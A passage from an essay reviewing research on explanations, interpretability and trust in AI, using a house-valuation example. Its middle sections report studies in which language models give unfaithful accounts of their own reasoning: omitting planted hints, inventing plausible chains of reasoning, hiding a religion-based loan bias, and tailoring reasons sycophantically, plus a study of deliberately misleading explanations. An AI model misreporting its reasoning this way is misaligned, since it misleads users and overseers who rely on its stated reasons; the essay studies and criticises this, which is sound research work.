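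Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model need not be less accurate when its inputs have a clear meaning, such as age or income. She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules learned from data on defendants in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors and was about equally accurate on the same data. It also gives clerks more chances to mistype something. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

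The bail study supports Rudin's main point. Only about one in eleven students who read the model's own rules trusted it, because the rules mentioned race and gender. Anyone who reads the Florida rules can likewise see that they treat young men and young women differently, and can argue about whether they should. In the house example, publishing the real formula would immediately reveal that it uses the minority share.

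Suppose the developer now actually adopts the distance formula. The explanation "near a large city: +$100,000" becomes faithful, but every house in the region keeps the same estimated price, and the estimates stay low in districts with many minority residents. The buyer can now see from the explanation which input the model uses, but still has to find out what that input stands in for.

An explanation can also be faithful to a model whose prices are inaccurate, as with the formula that starts $90,000 too high. Rudin recognises that anyone who trusts a medical model must also trust the database behind it. She describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's illness. She says that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but makes the significant concession that an explained black box would have too.

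*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a more careful case for readable models. It says they "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may just as well lead people to distrust them. This fits the bail study, but leaves open whether people know enough to make that decision well.

*Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people who bet on chess trust experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The paper proposes instead that users interact with the system and see how it performs. This is a convincing way to judge accuracy, but no comparison with past sales in the region would distinguish the model that uses distance from the one that uses the minority share. Someone would have to read the formula or test it on houses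 where the usual correlation between the two inputs doesn't hold.

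## Explanations written by language models

A buyer can read a price formula to check whether it uses distance or the minority share. Nobody can read a large language model that way, but a buyer can ask one to explain its price and get a clear paragraph within seconds. The system that gave the price also writes the explanation, whereas in the earlier examples a separate method or a developer supplied it.

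### What changes when a model writes its own reasons

A language model's explanation is written in ordinary prose, so it is easier to read than a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers that the user has to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw charts explaining an AI system's outputs, with or without text from a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their ratings of trust by about 0.26. These ratings don't measure whether people became better at judging the system.

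A model can also tailor its reasons to the reader. If a buyer mentions two young children when asking for a valuation, the model's explanation may focus on the local schools, whether or not they affected the price. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as one reason to doubt that such explanations are faithful. If a model adapts its reasons to what the buyer expects, the reasons will match those expectations even when the price is badly wrong. A match is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a formula.

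The process that caused a language model's mistake may also produce its explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies its first input by a random fraction, rounds down and adds the second input, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had evidently caused the error. A user who couldn't read code and asked Gemma to explain the function again would be relying on the same misreading.

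Language models can give reasons before or after they answer. Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought, and it can affect the answer because the model generates each new word from all the text so far, including its own. An explanation written afterwards cannot have affected the answer. Either kind can leave out something that did affect it.

### Hints, missing reasons and made-up ones

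In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that something planted in a prompt could change a language model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Later models trained to reason at length before answering have been more faithful than models without that training, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

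*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the computations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer. Nothing in the text showed that the reasoning was made up. The paper also argues that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. It also cites evidence that a model can keep writing out reasons long after it has settled on its answer. Either could happen when a model values a house, since it may be able to name a likely price straight from the description.

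*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests that a statement in the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. For the house, a researcher could change "the short commute adds value" to "the long commute lowers the value" and let the model finish. If the answer is still $310,000, the commute probably did not affect it.

Even when a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may be incomplete. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven language models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and looked for differences that changed the models' decisions but that the models rarely gave as reasons.

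In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It explained the rejection by calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and the approval by saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would probably find it sensible.

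One such pair could be due to chance, because language models often give different answers to the same question. But across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision changed, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues also found small effects in hiring, of about 3 to 5 points. They excluded many other factors because the models did cite them in their explanations. So the stated reasons had some value, but a bank could not have relied on them to reveal unequal treatment.

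### Predicting a model from its reasons

Tests that plant a hint or look for a hidden bias are designed to catch failures, so they can't show how useful explanations usually are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reasons help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's judgement of a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without.

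The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 75% of the time without explanations and 83% with them, the gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.25, or 32%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models. It also varied by subject, averaging 43% for judgements about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

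These results are good evidence that stated reasons usually carry information, but not all of that information depends on the model's self-knowledge. The team also gave the observer explanations from a model in a different family that had reached the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The other four families showed smaller differences, between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the consistent advantage of models' own explanations as a sign of self-knowledge. But the substitutes were nearly as informative, presumably because models often rely on obvious considerations that anyone would name.

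A plausible reason is therefore often a true one, which makes the exceptions harder to notice. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

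Researchers can check an individual explanation by experiment, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the renamed inputs. Their automated system changes part of a prompt, collects many responses and measures whether the behaviour changes. It runs 5 to 15 experiments for each case, at a cost of about $1 to $2. The system also explains each behaviour, but the team warns that many of these explanations, though often compelling, are probably partly wrong or incomplete, so the team scores predictions only against the measured results. The team also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict the effect of a change better than it could by reading the conversation.

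Users of commercial products have little evidence for judging whether a model's explanations are faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but their tests and reporting differ. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not systematically report such tests in the safety reports for its most advanced models.

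### Confidence without an explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its utility, meaning whether it helps people do what they set out to do. To measure utility, researchers have to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answer that comes with them, because the answer alone can have a very large effect.

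*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult a language model. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, and told it to answer briefly. In the second, third and fourth experiments, participants who consulted the model saw answers the researchers had saved earlier.

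The third experiment also measured people's confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI available, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
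| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

With no money at stake, access to bad advice made people about two and a half times as confident and about a third as likely to be right. Fewer people declined to answer when they had the advice, but that does not fully explain the higher confidence. Even if everyone who declined without AI had rated their confidence at zero, the others in that group would have averaged only about 36.

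In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined to answer still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. Payment helped somewhat. People with money at stake consulted the AI less often when they had the choice, and in all three experiments that used payments, they got more answers right with AI than people with nothing at stake did.

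If another team had shown people these wrong answers with a paragraph of reasons and compared them with people who had no AI, it would probably have found a huge rise in confidence and might have attributed the rise to the explanations. Marcoccia and colleagues' results don't show how much an explanation would add, because no group was assigned to receive one. The results also may not apply to an AI that is usually right.

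### Puzzles and legal arguments

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the AI's answer from the explanation. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. They answered each puzzle, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

| | Before any help | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
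|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Here the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, the reverse of what bare answers did in the film experiments. This may be because the puzzle solvers had already committed to an answer and knew that the AI was right only about 76% of the time. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly without improving accuracy. The explanations included heatmaps as well as text, and because they always came last, some of the rise may have come from having another look at the puzzle.

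In the second experiment, 100 people, in five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. People who read a language model's explanation found the right answer on 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong. People who instead saw the probability the AI gave each possible answer did so on 37.5%. The paper presents this as part of a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate.

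The paper's later title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, does not mention a paradox, and this experiment is too small to show that there is a general one. With 20 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the percentages represent 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. The paper reports highly significant differences in correction rates across the groups, but it gives the same test statistic for accuracy, which is very unlikely for two different measures.

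If real, a difference of this size would matter, but it might mean that the probabilities helped, not that the explanations did harm. People who read explanations were right on 57.0% of all the puzzles, slightly more than the 53.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The probabilities were useful because they were more spread out when the AI was likely to be wrong. Also, the explanations came from a language model, Claude 3.7, while a separate image model chose the answers.

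The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and gave the opposite result. It had 80 participants in four groups, and the AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
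| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the language model's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so greater compliance can't explain this result. They were also the only group to score above the AI's 60%. The probabilities helped little this time because the model usually gave its answer a very high probability, whether or not the answer was right.

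Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate them back into shapes. Another possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage and notice where the argument fails, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model actually chose its answer. The house buyer can't check the $310,000 figure this way, because the listing doesn't contain the necessary evidence.

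### The layout of the reasoning

The layout of an argument might also affect how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format. They then inserted one error into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find any error.

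| Format | Preferred overall | Saw an error in sound reasoning | Found the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A reusable template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

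The most popular format, a plan followed by its steps, produced more than twice as many false alarms as plain step-by-step reasoning. A false alarm here means pointing to a mistake in sound reasoning. That is not quite the same as rejecting a correct answer, though it may well lead to it. People also missed many more of the inserted errors in the plan format.

The numbers are small. The planned format was preferred by 13 people to 11, and the false-alarm rates are probably five people out of 26 against two out of 26. The difference in finding errors is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but the formats also differed in wording and length, so layout may be only part of the cause. The experiment does show that asking people which format they like is a poor way to find out which one helps them check. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as best for locating errors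 and for critical evaluation, but it had the highest false-alarm rate.

### Explanations meant to mislead

Language models can also write reasons for an answer known to be wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked more than 200 people to make decisions with AI advice. The advice was either correct, with an ordinary explanation, or incorrect, with an explanation meant to make it convincing. People reported nearly the same trust in both kinds of advice.

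Most of this trust failed the causal test of warrant, because it hardly changed when the advice went from right to wrong. Most participants said they had based their trust on the explanation, not on the facts or the AI system. The comparison doesn't show how much the deliberate manipulation increased trust, since people might have trusted an ordinary explanation of the same wrong answer almost as much.

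Misleading explanations worked best on harder tasks and when they resembled expert communication. People who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly were the most vulnerable. People were more easily misled about medicine and business, where they needed to know the facts to spot errors, than about mathematics and law, where they could follow the logic. This fits the LSAT result and suggests that a house buyer, who mostly lacks the facts, would be fairly easy to mislead. When people repeatedly noticed that explanations were misleading, their trust gradually fell.

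### Evidence that readers can check

An explanation can supply facts as well as an argument. For example, a buyer who reads that a similar house two streets away sold for $305,000 in March can check whether the sale took place and how similar the house was, whereas "near a large city" gives the buyer nothing new to look up.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use evidence and explanations when they have both. They gave 208 people eight claims each from fact-checking websites, with an AI system's verdict on whether each claim was true and the system's certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's certainty, which might point out that the documents conflicted. A third group saw text that only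 repeated the verdict and the percentage. Everyone had to decide within five minutes whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, with or without an explanation, and whether the AI was right or wrong. People with explanations used the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants tended to rely on the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and on the documents if they trusted it less. It is unclear from the study whether trust made people less inclined to check or good explanations produced the trust.

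These people had unusually good access to the evidence. In an early trial, participants read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, and the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to it. Outside an experiment, readers usually have to follow a link to see the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people opened at least one of an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

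*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that citing specifics improves decisions. In its quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%.

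When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one. In one case, a team and one AI, which was 95% confident, agreed on an answer. A second AI disagreed with only 80% confidence, but its explanation quoted the question. A player said they trusted its citation more, and the team switched to its answer, which was right.

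The players also responded to weaker signs that an AI was right. Gor and colleagues compared the features of explanations that predicted whether an AI was right with those that predicted whether players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were good signs of a right answer, but players relied more on whether the explanation contained quotations or shared words with the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked highly for both. Players could therefore also have trusted a system that quoted clues without understanding them.

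The researchers did not assign the explanations at random, so better AI systems may simply have cited more clues. When they coded why teams revised their answers, they attributed only 4.4% of decisions to explanations and 54.8% to agreement among the AI systems. Agreement could mislead teams, as it could with the separate verdicts on used cars. When one AI shared a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

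The teams got better with practice. When their two AI systems disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. By then they had seen each system answer many questions and knew which answers had been right.

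## What can justify confidence in a model

The quiz players learned which AI systems to trust by finding out which answers were right, and they could have learned much of this without reading the explanations. Some philosophers think a good track record is enough to justify believing a model's outputs. Critics reply that even an excellent one can leave out what a user most needs to know.

### Reliability without an explanation

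*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a view called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In the paper's example of an AI system that calculates chemotherapy doses, medical staff can justifiably believe a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it arrived at the figure. This is close to what Jacovi and Miller call extrinsic trust.

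Durán and Nico Formanek first developed the theory for computer simulations, in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They named four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable, and each has a counterpart for a house-price model:

- Developers can compare its results with known solutions and with real data, such as past sale prices.
- They can check whether a result depends on some arbitrary simplification, for instance by seeing whether prices jump when they measure distance by road instead of in a straight line.
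- They can look at how well similar methods have worked before.
- Experts, such as surveyors, can judge the model and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations alone cannot justify confidence in a model. If a second program draws a heatmap of what the first one did, the user needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. This is a good objection to trusting a SHAP chart without checking it, but it has less force against a price formula, which needs no second program to explain it. Researchers can also test heatmaps, as Adebayo and colleagues did by scrambling a network. But that tested the heatmap's reliability, so a reliabilist could accept it.

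Under the theory, a high test score is not enough to make a model reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using more than 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on the ranking measure that Caruana and colleagues used for their pneumonia models. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that a face does not reveal. Under the theory, reliability therefore also depends on whether a model fits established science and whether other researchers have debated and replicated its results.

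These additions avoid an absurd conclusion, but they weaken the contrast with explanation, because someone now has to judge whether the model's concepts make sense, which is much like checking a model against expectations. Durán also doesn't say how to weigh the different kinds of evidence when they conflict. Better testing alone might be enough to reject the network, since Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. If it did worse, it would be unreliable in the ordinary sense.

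### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by comparing it with drugs. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that patients improved.

London adds that medicine has often relied on sensible theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died more often than the control group, and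 the organisers stopped the trial early. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as in much of medicine, careful testing matters more than a good explanation of why something works. In such fields, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to more deaths.

However, a drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, whereas a held-out test usually measures only whether a model's predictions match old records. The pneumonia models did well on old records but would have endangered patients with asthma if hospitals had used them to decide whom to send home.

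London blames the use of the model in this case, not its opacity. The model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were then giving, but nobody had tested it for deciding who needed that care. London wants regulators to approve AI systems for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions, and to require trials that compare the systems with current practice. Afroogh and colleagues similarly propose that qualified experts certify AI systems by checking their predictions against real outcomes instead of trying to explain them afterwards.

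A proper trial would answer the objection, but discovering the asthma problem that way could have been dangerous. Caruana's colleagues found it by reading a rule, before any patient was at risk. London's argument shows that an explanation can't replace a test, but it leaves open the possibility that explanations can help people find out that a test is measuring the wrong thing.

### What a good record leaves out

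A model's past success may not carry over to new cases. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments that had some success in the United States. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best judgement, though some of the difference may reflect local medical customs rather than mistakes. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only in certain places.

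Reliabilists can allow for this by limiting every claim about reliability to a place and period. But users still have to notice when they are outside those limits, and knowing what the model relies on can help. For example, someone who knows that a model uses the district's minority share instead of distance will know that a change in the district's population makes the model's past record a poor guide.

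The same example illustrates a worry about fairness. A record of accuracy could not reveal that a model used the minority share, because the model that used distance would have an identical record. People commonly fear that opaque algorithms prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

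Durán and Jongsma can partly answer this, because they distinguish being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that reliably detects when a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, so the prediction can't settle what to do. Similarly, an accurate price doesn't settle whether a bank should lend less in districts with many minority residents.

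That answer helps only if someone knows there is an ethical question to ask, and the kind of readable formula Rudin recommends would alert them to it.

Durán and Jongsma do give transparency a role, but they describe it inconsistently. They write both that more transparency is not always necessary and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, as Ferrario and Loi point out. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of their critics' most common worries is how good an alternative to transparency their theory is. Blackman, who reviewed both sides of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

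A buyer can also learn little about a particular case from a model's good record. If the model is right 95% of the time, the buyer knows there is a 5% chance that this price is wrong, but can't tell whether it is. Ferrario and Loi propose that explanations may support public trust in the AI and its user as a pair. Their proposal addresses this problem because the user may catch some of the AI's errors.

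Ferrario and Loi argue that the public might need explanations as a substitute for test results. Developers can test an algorithm on thousands of cases, but data on how well each physician works with it is much harder to collect. Even if hospitals had this data, they would be unlikely to show it to patients, since a bad result would stigmatise the physician. Ferrario and Loi therefore suggest treating explainability as a sign that a physician and an algorithm are reliable together. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

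The experiments suggest that this sign is weak, since heatmaps did little to protect the Michigan clinicians from a biased model and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations overall. A hospital that provides explanations gives patients a reason for trust only if its physicians catch more errors with them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points to better evidence, a record of the person and the AI doing better together than either does alone. This extends reliabilism to the pair, and testing must then show whether explanations help.

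### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Whether it describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. Suppose an AI is asked which of four exits from a maze can be reached from the start. Finding out unaided may mean following dozens of dead ends. But if the AI draws a route, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the exit can be reached, even if the AI found the route by luck.

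Other explanations leave more open.

| Explanation | What the reader can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A route drawn through a maze | Whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall | Nothing |
| A source cited for a factual claim | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| Three recent sales of similar houses | Whether the sales took place and how similar the houses are | Whether the model left out cheaper sales |
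| "Near a large city: +$100,000" | Whether the house is near the city | Whether the amount or the price is right |

The three sales are more useful to a buyer than the line about the city, but they can mislead too. If three similar houses sold for about $310,000 and seven others for about $260,000, a model could cite only the first three. The buyer would find that every citation was accurate and still pay too much. It is safer to ask for all sales that meet a fixed description, such as houses of 90 to 110 m² sold within 2 km in the past six months.

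Fok and Weld think that most decisions people make with AI do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This fits the evidence that written reasons helped people with law-school logic questions but not with visual puzzles. Their account covers only decisions about individual answers, but an explanation can also teach people about the model itself. The students who saw the highlighted snow could already tell a wolf from a husky, but they learned that the classifier would fail on other photographs.

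### The cost of checking

People also have to make the effort to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people in five studies, most of which asked them to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The team expected people to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. Explanations made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving it. In easy mazes, where solving took little more effort than checking, explanations made little difference. People also relied on wrong answers less when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned them more money.

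The effort of using explanations may account for many of the disappointing results with them. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) note that it takes mental effort to evaluate an AI's decision and its explanation and then combine them with one's own judgement. If this is as much work as the task itself, and the participant earns a few cents for a right answer, accepting the AI's answer may be reasonable.

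A house buyer has much more at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's price would lead the buyer to overpay by $30,000, and that an independent valuation would catch half of such errors. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $1,500, so a valuation that costs $500 is worth buying.

But the buyer has to estimate the chance of error. If a sensible explanation convinces them that it is 1% instead of 10%, they will expect a valuation to save them only $150 on average and will skip it. So a convincing explanation can do harm even if it doesn't change the buyer's opinion of the house, because it makes a worthwhile check look like a waste of money.

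### Accuracy on similar cases

An easier way to decide which outputs to check is to look at how often the model has been right about similar cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They argue that people who know where this line is can work with the AI much better.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested ways of giving people this knowledge. They asked 272 participants to judge from census data whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of them. To estimate where the AI went wrong, the team trained a decision tree on its mistakes and used it to sort the people in the census data into groups. One set of participants saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the group each Californian belonged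 to. All participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

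Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they also did slightly better than the AI alone. The overall figure probably helped so little because it was the same for every prediction, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones to reject.

The scores are weak evidence that figures for similar cases work better than an overall figure. The two groups' scores differed by only 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The team also recruited the people without AI separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to work with or without an AI. How often people followed the AI is more informative. The next table compares their odds of following it with the odds for people who saw only its predictions.

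| | Confidence shown | Accuracy on similar people shown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 2.1 times the odds | 2.2 times the odds |
| The AI was wrong and the figure was low | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| The AI was wrong and the figure was high | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

People followed the figures, which helped them when the figures were informative and hurt them when they were not. The researchers had chosen the cases so that four of the AI's eight mistakes came with a misleadingly high figure. Better figures would mislead people less often, but the decision tree could identify the AI's mistakes only 66% of the time, on data where guessing would have given 50%.

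*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers and a new colleague, applies these results to medicine. Its abstract describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this, because in those cases people who saw that accuracy figure followed the AI more than people who saw only its predictions. They followed it less than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

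A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions given 90% confidence turn out to be right. It must also vary between cases. A model that is right 80% of the time could give every prediction 80% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell which predictions were more likely to be wrong. A model that predicts house prices can express its confidence as a range. About 80% of sale prices should fall inside its 80% ranges, and the ranges should be wider for unusual houses.

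People respond to figures showing how certain an AI is. Sun reports confidence ratings from what appears to be the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. Explanations made no significant difference to these ratings.

Information about similar cases can also make people less confident but better informed. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants tried to predict a classifier's answers, and some saw explanations that showed similar examples. Those who saw the examples had an average confidence of 4.75 out of 7, against 4.89 for the others, but they were right more often at any given level of confidence. Researchers using a questionnaire that equated higher confidence with success would have counted this as a failure.

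Even perfect information about when to trust a model has limited value if the model and the person make the same mistakes. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested ways to help people judge whether they or the AI were more likely to be right about a given case. People and the AI together did only about 3–4% better than either alone. There were few cases that only one of them could get right, so choosing well between them could not improve the results much.

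### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tried this in 2021 with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to ask for it.

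Taken together, these three obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings would probably reject the most effective one. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who do not.

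Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting the odd price once they had written down their own. But committing to an answer can make people stubborn. In the visual puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed. This is sensible if people's confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. But they solved far fewer puzzles than the AI typically did, so many of them probably kept their own answers too often. Answering first works best for people who know enough to give a useful first answer.

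### What a house buyer could rely on

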